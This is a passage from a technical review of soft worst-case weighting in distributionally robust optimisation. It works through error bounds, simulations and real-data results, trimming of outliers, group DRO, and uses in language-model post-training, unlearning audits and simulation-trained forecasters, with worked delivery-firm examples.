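|V(θ) − φ(R_{p_*}(θ))| ≤ M_φ · [ n/(α + n) · Δ_n + α/(α + n) · K + γK²/2 ]

The first term is sampling error, and the second allows for a bad prior guess p_0. If the risk under p_0 is never far from the true risk, that smaller distance can replace the K in the second term. The third term comes from the curvature of φ.

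A bound on excess risk follows quickly. Let θ_n minimise V and θ_* minimise the true risk. Since V(θ_n) ≤ V(θ_*), θ_n can be worse than θ_* only because V is inaccurate at one point or the other, so

φ(R_{p_*}(θ_n)) − φ(R_{p_*}(θ_*)) ≤ 2 · max over θ of |V(θ) − φ(R_{p_*}(θ))|

Standard learning theory bounds Δ_n for model classes of limited complexity, and any such bound carries over to the excess risk of θ_n.

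The third term doesn't depend on n. For the exponential φ, γ is 1/β and M_φ is exp(K/β). With K = β = 1, the third term alone adds 2.72 to the bound on the excess, but the left-hand side cannot exceed φ(1) − φ(0) = 1.72. So the theorem gives no information at any sample size, and the same holds for every β below about 1.4K.

To prove consistency, Bariletto and Ho therefore let φ approach a straight line as the sample grows. With the exponential form, this means β_n → ∞. If Δ_n also goes to zero, the true risk of θ_n approaches the lowest possible, and if θ_n converges, its limit minimises the true risk. They compare this with Wasserstein balls whose radius shrinks as data accumulate. But the caution in V already shrinks like 1/n at a fixed β, and increasing β_n reduces it further. The theorem also doesn't apply to their simulations, which use β = 1.

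They also prove that, for suitable choices of α, β, T and N at each n, the scaled error √n(θ̂ − θ_*) has the same normal limit as in empirical risk minimisation. In the proof, they choose these values so that θ̂ almost minimises the empirical risk. With these choices, the method therefore performs the same as ordinary training in the limit.

### A smaller curvature term

The constant term comes from the way the proof expands φ. It uses a Taylor expansion around the true risk and bounds the squared difference (R_p − R_{p_*})² by K², even though Q concentrates as n grows. Expanding around the predictive risk R_p̄ works better:

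φ(R_p) = φ(R_p̄) + φ'(R_p̄)(R_p − R_p̄) + ½φ''(c)(R_p − R_p̄)²

for some c between R_p and R_p̄. The average of R_p over Q is exactly R_p̄, so the middle term averages to zero. The average of the squared difference is the variance of R_p, which is Var(h)/(α + n + 1) for a Dirichlet process. A loss between 0 and K has a variance of at most K²/4, and φ'' is at most γM_φ, so

0 ≤ V(θ) − φ(R_p̄(θ)) ≤ M_φ · γK²/(8(α + n + 1))

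The remaining difference, between φ(R_p̄) and φ(R_{p_*}), gives the same first two terms as before, but the curvature term is smaller by a factor of 4(α + n + 1). With K = β = 1, n = 100 and α close to zero, its contribution to the excess bound falls from 2.72 to 0.0067.

Consistency doesn't require β to grow. The exponential φ has slope at least 1 everywhere, so the excess true risk is no larger than the excess in φ. If Δ_n goes to zero, so does the excess risk at any fixed β.

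Even the improved bound gives no reason to prefer weighting to plain averaging. Plain averaging corresponds to a linear φ, which has M_φ = 1 and γ = 0 and so minimizes the bound. This doesn't show that averaging is better, because the upper bounds for both methods could be loose, but none of the theorems compares the two methods directly.

No theorem could guarantee an improvement for every true distribution, because weighting sometimes increases the excess risk. Suppose the delivery firm has data on twenty trips and sets α close to zero and β to 1. If the true share of ring-road trips is 0.3, the excess risk of plain averaging averages about 0.029 over all possible samples, and weighting reduces it by about a tenth. If the true share is 0.8, the excess risk is only about 0.0036, but weighting increases it by about 7 per cent.

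Weighting pulls θ towards the min-max choice, 4/3. At a share of 0.3 the best θ is 1.37, so the pull usually corrects errors. At 0.8 the best θ is 1.06, and the pull is usually in the wrong direction. The weighting works like shrinkage towards a particular value, and it helps when that value is near the best θ.

### Ninety features, five of which matter

In two simulations, Bariletto and Ho report that the weighted method predicted better on average and varied less between samples. The main simulation is a linear regression with 100 observations and 90 features. Each feature has variance 1 and each pair has covariance 0.3. The first five coefficients are 1, the other 85 are 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Bariletto and Ho drew 200 such samples and tested each fitted model on 5,000 new observations. They compared the weighted criterion at β = 1 with its neutral version, β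 = ∞, and with ordinary least squares. The second simulation used the same features for logistic regression.

Least squares is easy to beat here. With normally distributed features, its expected squared error on a new observation is

0.25 × (1 + 90/(100 − 90 − 1)) = 2.75

compared with 0.25 for a model that knows the true coefficients. Almost any method that pulls the coefficients towards zero would improve on it. The informative comparison is with the neutral version, which is meant to differ only in the weights.

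Those weights are nearly equal. Training starts at θ = 0, where the prediction error is y itself. The variance of y is 5 from the five features, 20 × 0.3 = 6 from their covariances and 0.25 from the noise, or 11.25 in total. Since y is normal, y² has a standard deviation of √2 × 11.25 = 15.9. The factor of 0.001 on the loss reduces this to 0.0159. The risk under a random distribution from the exact posterior then has a standard deviation of

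0.0159/√101 = 0.0016

With T = 50, the variance is three times as large, so the standard deviation is 0.0027. At β = 1 the weight is exp(R_p), so it varies by only about 0.3 per cent between sampled distributions. The corresponding penalty is about 0.03 per cent of the average risk.

As the model fits better, the risks fall and the weights become even more similar. In the logistic simulation, the weights start out equal because every data point has a loss of log 2 when θ = 0.

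If both versions started from the same point, took the same steps and differed only in these weights, their results should be almost indistinguishable. A clear difference would therefore suggest that something else differed too.

### Early stopping and resampling

One candidate is the length of training. Gradient descent that starts at zero and stops early leaves some coefficients near zero, much as a ridge penalty does. According to the paper, the number of passes was set "after visual inspection of convergence of the criterion value". This is a natural way to decide when to stop, but the criterion can look flat while θ is still moving slowly in directions that barely affect the training loss.

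With 90 features and 100 observations, such directions exist. Suppose the features have a mean square of λ along some direction. The step size is 50/(100 + √t) and the loss has a factor of 0.001, so the first pass over 300 distributions closes about 1 − exp(−0.27λ) of the gap. For λ = 0.7, that is 17 per cent. In the weakest direction, λ is only about 0.002, so the first pass closes about 0.05 per cent. Because the steps get smaller, closing most of the gap would take roughly nine million updates, or 30,000 passes. The paper reports a running time of less than a second, which is far too short for that many updates.

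Least squares has its largest errors in these directions because the data contain so little information about them. Leaving the coefficients along them close to zero could account for much of the improvement over least squares.

Early stopping may also explain the improvement over the neutral version, depending on how Bariletto and Ho fitted that version. They describe it as equivalent to ridge regression with penalty α, but don't state whether they solved the ridge problem exactly or used the same gradient descent. An exact solution would have had little regularisation, because they set α between 0.01 and 0.1, which is smaller than the data's sum of squares even along the weakest direction (about 0.2).

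The small α also makes the prior hard to sample. On average, only 1.5 to 15 of the 15,000 stored atoms come from p_0. That is too few random points to penalise 90 coefficients evenly, which is another way the sampled criterion differs from exact ridge regression.

Resampling is another possible explanation. A sampled distribution with 50 atoms contains about 40 of the 100 records, with unequal weights, so each gradient step is noisy. Across all 300 distributions, each record's total weight varies by about 10 per cent around its average, much more than the 0.3 per cent variation in the soft worst-case weights. But it isn't clear that this variation would help. At full convergence, random weights on the records usually make least squares slightly less accurate, so any benefit would probably come from the noise in a run that hasn't converged.

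A simple experiment would separate these explanations by replacing φ' with 1 while keeping the stored distributions, step sizes and number of passes the same. If the advantage remained, it could not be due to the weights. Repeating the comparison with the original loss instead of the scaled one would test the method at a level of caution where the weights matter.

### A mean estimate that starts at the answer

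The third simulation estimates the mean of a normal distribution from 13 observations. Ten come from that distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and three are outliers. Bariletto and Ho write the outlier distribution as N(0, 5), but use 5 as its mean when they set the prior, so the calculation here takes the mean to be 5. They report that the weighted method's estimates were closer to 0 on average than those from the neutral version or the sample mean.

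This is surprising, because the exact criterion moves the estimate in the opposite direction. The sample mean averages 15/13 = 1.15. The prior guess p_0 is also centred at 1.15, so averaging it in doesn't change the expected estimate. The weights then favour distributions with higher risk, which here are the ones with more outliers.

The variance of the loss confirms the direction. Let m, μ_2, μ_3 and μ_4 be the mean and the second, third and fourth central moments of the data distribution. For squared error,

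Var((ξ − θ)²) = μ_4 − μ_2² + 4(m − θ)μ_3 + 4(m − θ)²μ_2

At θ = m, the slope of this expression is −4μ_3. The outliers are all on the right, so μ_3 is positive, and raising θ towards the outliers reduces the variance. With the loss multiplied by 0.001 and β = 1, θ shifts by only about 0.001, but it moves away from 0.

However, the algorithm starts at θ = 0, the correct answer. With the paper's step size, the first pass closes about 10 per cent of the gap between 0 and the minimiser, and ten passes close about 59 per cent. A run stopped after ten passes would therefore end near 0.68 and look much more accurate than the minimiser, which is 1.15. Fifty passes would get within about 3 per cent of the minimiser, so early stopping may not have happened here. Starting from θ = 5, or computing the minimiser exactly, would show whether it did.

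### Three real datasets

The real-data experiments use very small training sets. For the Pima diabetes data, Bariletto and Ho set aside 300 of 768 women for training, divided them into 15 groups of 20, and used cross-validation to choose α and the strength of the L1 (LASSO) penalty. They then divided the 300 women again, fitted each method to each group, and tested the fitted models on the other 468 women. The wine data had ten training groups of 30 wines, and the liver data had ten groups of 20 patients.

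On the diabetes data, the weighted method had an average loss of 0.0006, compared with 0.0007 for the L1 penalty, and standard deviations of 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.2 × 10⁻⁵. The table gives all results in thousandths, with the standard deviation across training groups after each mean:

| Dataset | No penalty | L1 penalty | Weighted Dirichlet process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (logistic loss) | 14.2 ± 12.7 | 0.7 ± 0.062 | 0.6 ± 0.040 |
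| Wine quality (squared error) | 1.4 ± 0.4 | 0.9 ± 0.080 | 0.9 ± 0.060 |
| Liver disorders (squared error) | 1.2 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.1 | 0.7 ± 0.067 |

The weighted method is at least as good as the L1 penalty in every row, and its standard deviation is 25 to 36 per cent lower. On the diabetes data, its standard deviation is 0.64 times that of the L1 penalty, although the paper describes this as "almost half".

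These ratios are uncertain because there are few training groups. On the diabetes data, the ratio of the two variances is about 2.5. If the true variances were equal and the 15 fits of each method were independent, a ratio at least this far from 1 would occur about one time in ten. The evidence from the other two datasets is weaker, with only ten fits per method. The methods were trained on the same data, so a paired test could be more sensitive, but it would need the individual results.

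A logistic loss of 0.0006 would require nearly perfect predictions, which is not a realistic result after training on 20 women. The reported losses almost certainly include the factor of 0.001 from the simulations. Dividing by it gives an L1 loss of about 0.7. This is close to log 2 = 0.693, the loss of a model that has all its coefficients at zero and gives every woman a 50 per cent chance of diabetes. About 35 per cent of the women in the dataset have diabetes, and predicting 35 per cent for everyone would give a loss of 0.65. The means are reported to only one significant digit, so it's hard to tell whether the weighted method did any better than 0.65.

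The regressions look more useful. Their responses are standardised, so always predicting the average would give a squared error of about 1. The model's errors of 0.9 for wine and 0.7 for liver disorders mean it explains roughly 10 and 30 per cent of the variance.

None of these three comparisons isolates the effect of the weighting. The Dirichlet process method and the L1 method differ in their penalties, fitting algorithms and weights, and the tables contain no neutral version with the same α. A ridge-like penalty may have suited these datasets better than an L1 penalty.

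### Experiments with two data sources

Bariletto and colleagues tested the hierarchical version, in which related sources share information. In their main simulation, each of two sources had 100 observations and 95 features, of which five mattered, and the two sources' coefficients were correlated. They chose the concentrations using ten simulated datasets and then tested the methods on 100 more. The hierarchical method had lower and less variable error than least squares, and did better than the ordinary Dirichlet process method, whether they pooled the sources or kept them separate. A similar experiment with median regression gave broadly the same result.

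These comparisons support sharing information between sources. They don't test the transformation φ, because there was no hierarchical method with a straight-line φ.

The authors also predicted diabetes in pairs of age groups from a large US health survey, training on 50 patients per group. They used logistic regression for one pair and a support vector machine with a smoothed hinge loss for the other. The next table again gives the mean losses in thousandths. Its last column contains the loss of a model with all coefficients at zero, on the assumption that these results also include the factor of 0.001:

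| Age group and loss | Separate fits | Pooled fit | Hierarchical method | All coefficients zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 5, logistic | 5.27 | 1.06 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Group 8, logistic | 4.29 | 1.04 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Group 9, smoothed hinge | 5.17 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Group 12, smoothed hinge | 3.58 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The hierarchical method did much better than the separate and pooled fits, and its standard deviations were much smaller. But in all four cases, a model that ignored the patients' data would have had a lower loss. The separate and pooled fits badly overfitted 50 or 100 patients with 20 features, so a method could beat them just by keeping its coefficients small. A well-tuned ridge penalty would have been a more demanding comparison.

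### What outliers do

A distribution can have a high risk simply because some of its data are corrupted. Bariletto and colleagues tested the effect by replacing 5 per cent of the observations in their linear regression with draws from a very different distribution. The training loss fell and levelled off as usual, but the error on new data grew, became unstable and ended up higher than that of ordinary least squares.

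They attribute the failure to the extra weight on batches with many outliers. The size of this effect can be estimated. Tilting the posterior changes the expected probability of record i from p̄_i to approximately

p̄_i · [1 + (h_i − R_p̄)/(β(α + n + 1))]

so a record gains influence in proportion to how far its loss exceeds the average. Suppose an outlier has a prediction error of 50, about fifteen times the standard deviation of y. Its squared error is 2,500, or 2.5 after scaling. With β = 1 and n = 100, it gains about 2.5 per cent in weight, or about 7 per cent with T = 50. If the experiment kept the earlier scaling, the weights alone could have caused the failure only if the outliers were much larger than this. Without the scaling, the same outlier would have a loss far above β(α + n) and would dominate training.

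Squared error is sensitive to outliers even without weighting, so the least-squares fit suffers from them too. In this experiment, the error on new data got worse as training continued, so stopping earlier would have given a better model.

### Trimming the worst-fitting records

The proposed remedy comes from Zhai and colleagues, who found in 2021 that ordinary DRO becomes unstable when the data contain outliers. Their method, Distributionally and Outlier Robust Optimization (DORO), ignores the worst-fitting examples at each gradient step. Bariletto and colleagues adapt it to V by minimising

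V^ε(θ) = the smallest V(θ) obtainable by removing a share ε of the records

The learner is optimistic about which records are genuine, and then cautious about the distribution that produced the rest. In practice, each step works as follows:

1. Take a stored distribution and find the atoms that came from the training data.
2. Rank those atoms by their current loss and drop the worst share ε.
3. Rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to one.
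4. Compute the risk, the weight φ' and the gradient from the remaining atoms.

Atoms from p_0 always stay. (The rank condition in the printed algorithm keeps the best-fitting share ε instead of dropping the worst, which contradicts the text and is presumably a slip.)

In the contaminated regression, trimming made the error on new data stable and lower than that of least squares, although it didn't reduce the training criterion. The authors report the same pattern over 200 repetitions.

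ε must be at least as large as the true share of outliers, and in practice somewhat larger. With 5 per cent contamination, a sampled distribution of 50 atoms contains 2.5 outliers on average, but about 24 per cent of these distributions contain four or more. If the algorithm drops three atoms from each distribution, those with four or more outliers still contain some, and φ' gives them extra weight.

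The theoretical support depends on how closely the trimmed empirical risk matches the true risk. The authors bound the excess of φ by a vanishing term plus a multiple of the largest gap between the two risks over all θ. That gap generally doesn't vanish, because trimming also removes genuine records with high losses. For example, if the delivery firm has clean data, a true ring-road share of 0.3 and ε = 0.05, the trimmed risk at θ = 1.5 approaches 0.447 as the data accumulate, while the true risk is 0.475.

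The main practical difficulty with trimming is that it can drop valid data with high losses. In the firm's original sample, the four ring-road trips are valid but have the highest losses at θ = 1.5. With ε = 0.05, the firm drops one of them, and θ rises to 1.57. With ε = 0.2, it drops all four, and θ rises to 2, which fits the city trips exactly. The loss on a ring-road trip is then 4, so these trips look even more like outliers. If their true share is 0.3, the risk at θ = 2 is 1.2, compared with 0.475 at the untrimmed θ = 1.5.

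As with the faulty record earlier, the firm can't tell from the loss alone whether a record is wrong or merely unusual. It needs other information, such as a fault report for the clock or a map showing which trips used the ring road. Without that, it can at least inspect the records that trimming removes. If they are all from the same road, they are probably not random errors.

*Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) points out a related problem with parametric models. When the assumed model is wrong, the ambiguity set must be enlarged until it contains the true distribution, which leads to overly conservative decisions. The paper proposes building the set from a posterior that is itself robust to misspecification. For the delivery firm, that would mean limiting the influence of suspect records when forming its beliefs, before any worst-case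 weighting, but it would still have to decide which records to suspect.

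## What happens when the distributions are known groups or simulated processes?

Even if every record is correct, the delivery firm may not know which depot will handle next year's work. Suppose it knows that ring-road trips make up exactly 30 per cent of the old depot's work and 60 per cent of the new depot's, and thinks the two depots are equally likely to handle next year's work. Q then gives probability 1/2 to each of two known distributions. The plain average risk is lowest at θ = 1.23, where the risk is 0.48 for the old depot and 0.37 for the new one. Weighting at β = 0.1 moves θ to 1.27 and narrows the gap between the two risks from 0.11 to 0.07.

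The formulas for V and its gradient are the same as before, but the caution no longer decreases as n grows, because extra records would measure the two shares more precisely without showing who will get the contract. The candidates could also be groups of patients, simulators or safety tests. The analyst then chooses Q according to how much each candidate matters, and has to justify that choice without a posterior.

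### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied large networks trained on labelled groups. Every training example carries a group label g, and group DRO minimises the largest group risk:

min_θ max_g R_g(θ)

They chose groups in which an easy shortcut fails. In the Waterbirds photographs, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a network can score well on average by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 photographs. In MultiNLI, a network judges whether a second sentence follows from the first. Words like "never" in the second sentence usually signal a contradiction, and the smallest group is the 1,521 of 206,175 pairs in which the second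 sentence contains such a word but does follow from the first.

The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each of the m groups and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group g at random and draw one example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q × loss), where η_q is a small step size, and rescale the weights to add up to one.
3. Move θ against q_g times the gradient of the example's loss.

If θ stayed fixed, the algorithm would visit each group about t/m times in t steps, so q_g would become roughly proportional to exp(η_q t R_g/m), the soft worst-case weight at temperature β = m/(η_q t). This temperature falls as t grows, so the weights approach the hard maximum. Because the losses add up in the exponent, noise from single examples largely averages out when η_q is small. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-case risk at the average of all the θ values comes within a multiple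 of 1/√t of the optimum.

The table shows accuracy on new data from the worst group. "Upweighting" means sampling every group equally often throughout training. The tuned columns use a penalty and stopping time chosen using validation data.

| Dataset | Ordinary, fits all data | Group DRO, fits all data | Ordinary, tuned | Upweighting, tuned | Group DRO, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
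| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

The paper's most striking comparison is less fair than this one because it uses a strong penalty on large network weights, which lowered ordinary training's accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 per cent to 21.3. Group DRO reached 84.6 per cent with the same penalty. In the tuned comparison, upweighting alone gives 24 of the 28 points gained on Waterbirds and about 36 of the 41 on CelebA. Adapting the group weights during training matters most on MultiNLI, where upweighting does slightly worse than ordinary training. Tuned group DRO lowers average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

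With convex losses, the robust θ also minimises the average loss under some fixed weighting. This may not hold when the losses are non-convex. Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex problem with two data points in which the robust θ has a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a θ with a worst loss of 1.0.

### Networks that fit all their training data

Once a network fits every training example, all the group risks on the training data are close to zero. The soft weights exp(R_g/β) are then nearly equal, and even very unequal weights could reduce these risks only slightly.

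A small classifier shows how the influence of the weights disappears. Suppose a score a(x − c) separates a negative example at x = −1 from a positive one at x = 1. The boundary is at c, and a measures how steep the score is. Give the positive example k times the weight of the negative one and use an exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss when predictions are confident:

exp(−a(1 + c)) + k exp(−a(1 − c))

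For a given a, the best boundary is

c = −log(k)/(2a)

With k = 10, the weight moves the boundary by 0.58 when a = 2 but by only 0.01 when a = 100. Training without a penalty keeps increasing a, because steeper scores always reduce the loss on examples the classifier already gets right. A strong penalty or early stopping keeps the value of a low, so the weights still move the boundary.

The experiments largely agree. On CelebA, group DRO gained nothing when the network fitted all the training data, but early stopping raised its worst-group accuracy to 88.3 per cent. Sagawa and colleagues also cite experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting had little effect on networks without regularisation. On Waterbirds, however, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0 to 76.9 per cent even when the network fitted all the training data, although the paper's text reports no improvement for such networks.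 Many different networks fit the same data, and weights can affect which of them the optimiser reaches by acting early in training.

Regularisation also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, but not equally for all groups. With a strong penalty on Waterbirds, the gap was still 15.4 points for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's training risk, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. In soft weighting, this would multiply the group's weight by exp(C/(β√n_g)). On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points.

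Training on fresh examples avoids much of the problem. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, note that language models see most examples at most once in the later stages of training. A model can't lower its loss on a new example by memorising it first. Recent results for language models are therefore more favourable to weighting, but they don't show that weighting works in a network that has already fitted all its data.

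### Noise that no model can remove

A group can have a high risk because the model fits it badly or because its outcomes are unpredictable. Suppose the firm must use one θ for 1 km trips on two roads. On the quiet road, every trip takes 2 minutes. On the busy road, a level crossing makes the times vary, with a mean of 3 minutes and a variance of 4. With squared error, the risks are

R_quiet = (θ − 2)² and R_busy = 4 + (θ − 3)²

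No θ can reduce the 4. With equal prior weights, the choices are:

| Criterion | θ | Quiet road | Busy road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.50 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Soft weighting, β = 1 | 2.96 | 0.91 | 4.00 |
| Hard maximum | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Going from the plain average to the hard maximum reduces the busy road's risk by 0.25 and raises the quiet road's by 0.75. At θ = 3, the busy road's risk is at its minimum, but with β = 1 the busy road still gets about 20 times the quiet road's weight.

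One reply is to weight each group by its excess risk. Let r_g be the lowest risk that any allowed θ achieves in group g, and replace the weight exp(R_g/β) by

exp((R_g − r_g)/β) = exp(−r_g/β) · exp(R_g/β)

The excess risks are (θ − 2)² and (θ − 3)², so the choice returns to 2.5 at every β. The right-hand side shows that using excess risk is ordinary soft weighting with different prior weights. At β = 1, it multiplies the busy road's prior weight by exp(−4), about 0.018. Mandi and colleagues' switch from travel time to regret in the earlier route example works the same way.

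This weakens the firm's worst-case guarantee. If all its work moves to the busy road, the risk at θ = 2.5 is 4.25, whereas the hard maximum kept the risk at or below 4.00 for any mix of the two roads. Excess risk makes sense when the aim is to share out the improvement a model can make, and absolute risk makes sense when the firm has to pay for every late delivery.

The larger practical difficulty is estimating r_g. Suppose the firm has five trips on the busy road and fits a separate average to them. The expected squared error is 4 × 4/5 = 3.2 on those five trips and 4 × 6/5 = 4.8 on new ones, but the true minimum is 4. At β = 1, using 3.2 would give the road about 2.2 times the correct weight, and using 4.8 would give it less than half. Both estimates approach the true minimum as the group grows, but small groups are often the ones the analyst wants to protect.

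### Language models with several sources of data

Irreducible risk matters for language models because they usually learn by raising the probability of the training text. If half of all suitable answers start with "Yes" and half with "Sure", the expected loss on the first word can't be lower than log 2 ≈ 0.69. A source of free conversation may therefore have a higher loss than a source of short calculations, even after the model has learned both as well as it can.

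Zang and colleagues train on one source at a time. They keep a moving average of each source's loss, add a margin that grows while the source goes unused, and choose the source with the highest total. The method makes a hard choice with some exploration, rather than weighting sources softly. The worst source changed an average of 41 times per 1,000 steps when models learned from example answers, 31 times when they learned from preferences between answers, and 20 times in reinforcement learning. Some of these changes may be noise in the averages, but fixed weights could not adapt to real changes.

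Zang and colleagues report better results on the worst source than with standard sampling. Their "regret" compares the worst source's loss with the best achievable worst-case loss, so it is not an excess risk of the kind just described, and the noise problem remains. Their guaranteed average regret for convex losses also shrinks slowly. It is of order (K/T)^(1/4) for K sources and T steps, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many steps.

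Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) come closer to soft worst-case weighting in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,100 mathematics problems. Their baseline, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write four answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above that problem's average. Panaganti and colleagues sorted the problems into ten bins by how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded, and moved problems between bins as the model improved. They then multiplied each problem's update by the exponential of its bin's smoothed loss, up to a cap.

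They also tested a second method that leaves these weights alone and gives some bins more than four attempts and others fewer, with the same average. The table shows the percentage of test problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct, at each run's best checkpoint:

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | Weighted problems | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
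| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Weighting raised overall scores by 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points, which Panaganti and colleagues report as relative gains of 9 to 13 per cent. Reallocating attempts raised them about as much. In a smaller experiment on another mathematics benchmark, accuracy for the worst group was 33.9 per cent with GRPO and 39.6 per cent with weighting.

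The comparison with GRPO doesn't fully isolate the effect of the weights. Panaganti and colleagues don't normalise the weights, so they can also change the average step size. A control that multiplied every update by the same average factor would separate the two effects.

The loss that determines the weights also may not distinguish easy problems from hard ones. GRPO standardises the scores of the four answers to each problem so that they average zero. Before any update on those answers, the paper's formula therefore gives every problem an average loss of zero, apart from a penalty for drifting from the original model. Updates can then create differences in loss, but it isn't clear that these measure difficulty. The reported weights were highest in bins 6 to 8 of a range from 0 to 9, so they didn't concentrate on the hardest problems.

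Standardising does stop problems that are currently out of reach from dominating training the way the busy road does. If all four answers are wrong, all the standardised scores are zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, however large its weight.

### Weighting tests instead of data

The candidates can also be tests that a model should pass. *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2026) uses soft weights in machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose specified knowledge. It considers teams in which three copies of a model each write a message and a fourth combines the messages into an answer. The final answer may omit a forgotten fact while the messages still contain enough clues to reconstruct it.

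Their method uses seven tests, or audits. Two score the answers of the single model and the team. In the other five, a separate model tries to reconstruct the fact from one of the three messages, from all three together, or from the messages and the final answer. An audit's risk is the average share of the reference answer's words recovered in the right order, and its weight is proportional to exp(risk/T), with temperature T = 0.1.

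The method estimates the weights on one batch of questions and the gradients on another, because estimates from the same batch would be correlated. But the first batch has only four questions, so if an audit's score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, its average has a standard error of 0.15. An error of that size changes the audit's weight relative to the others by a factor of exp(1.5), or about 4.5, although errors that affect all audits equally cancel out.

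Liu and colleagues tested the weighting separately by comparing soft weighting with equal weights on the same seven audits. The highest audit risk averaged 22.1 per cent with equal weights and 19.4 per cent with soft weighting, and both versions retained other knowledge about equally well. Soft weighting lowered the highest risk in all three pairs of training runs, by 2.9, 4.1 and 1.1 points, but a paired t-test on so few runs gives a p-value of about 0.09.

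Most of the improvement came from adding the audits. In the one run where all three versions had the same computing budget, the highest risk was 38.7 per cent after training on the final answers alone, 22.2 per cent with equal weights on all seven audits, and 19.3 per cent with soft weights. The soft weighting was also fairly mild. Based on the risks measured at the end of training, the riskiest audit would get between a quarter and a third of the total weight, compared with a seventh under equal weights.

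Some of the risk is irreducible here too, since a reader can guess some words of an answer without any leaked knowledge. Liu and colleagues trained another model without the data to be forgotten, and its risk on the audit with all messages was 21.4 per cent, higher than the weighted method's 19.3. When the reconstructing model could write only 64 tokens (word pieces) instead of 96, the retrained model had the lower risk, at 9.8 per cent against 14.3. Whether the weighted method left more risk than the retrained model therefore depends on the length of the reconstruction.

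### Simulated processes

A simulator can supply as many candidate distributions as the analyst wants. In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) train neural networks on simulated data alone to estimate and forecast time series. The analyst specifies a "world", a distribution over processes that could generate a series. This distribution plays the role of Q and does not change with the number of series simulated.

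At each training step, their robust version draws J processes from the world and simulates R series from each. It averages the network's loss over the R series to get an estimated risk r_j, and minimises

(1/ψ) log Σ_j exp(ψ r_j)

Apart from a constant, this is the entropic value for the J sampled processes at β = 1/ψ. Using repeated series from each process keeps one unlucky series from having too much effect on the weights. With R = 1, the method would weight individual series instead of processes. As with other sampled weights, a small R exaggerates differences in risk, and a small J misses rare, high-risk processes.

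Their clearest test uses simple exponential smoothing, a forecasting model in which a number α between 0 and 1 sets how quickly the estimated level follows new observations. The networks had to estimate α from 16 observations. One network minimised the average risk and the other the log-sum-exp objective, with α drawn uniformly in both cases, so this comparison does isolate the objective:

| Estimator | Mean squared error | Average squared bias |
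|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.093 | 0.014 |
| Network, average risk | 0.037 | 0.013 |
| Network, soft worst case | 0.038 | 0.006 |

The soft worst-case network also had the lowest maximum risk over α, with almost no increase in average error. The paper's text gives the increase as 5 per cent of the root mean squared error, but the rounded figures in its table imply less than 3 per cent. Maximum likelihood is a weak comparison at this length, because always answering α = 0.5 would have a mean squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. Montero-Manso and Scharth don't give the value of ψ or the variation between training runs, so it is hard to tell how much caution produced this result or how reliably it would recur.

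They then tested forecasts on the yearly series from the M3 forecasting competition. The soft worst-case network's largest error was about 85 per cent of maximum likelihood's, but its errors on the easiest series were slightly larger. Its advantage over the network trained on average risk was smaller. The largest error comes from a single series, so it is a fragile measure.

Montero-Manso and Scharth note that irreducible noise makes such tests difficult. It can also distort the training. In simple exponential smoothing with noise of variance 1, even a forecaster who knew α and the current level would have an expected squared error of

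1 + (h − 1)α²

at h steps ahead. Six steps ahead, that ranges from 1 when α is close to 0 to 6 when α is close to 1. At ψ = 1, this difference alone would give the second kind of process about 150 times the weight of the first, even if the network forecast both perfectly. A simulator offers a remedy that the firm doesn't have for its busy road. The analyst knows the process behind each series, so they can calculate the minimum error and subtract it before computing the weights.
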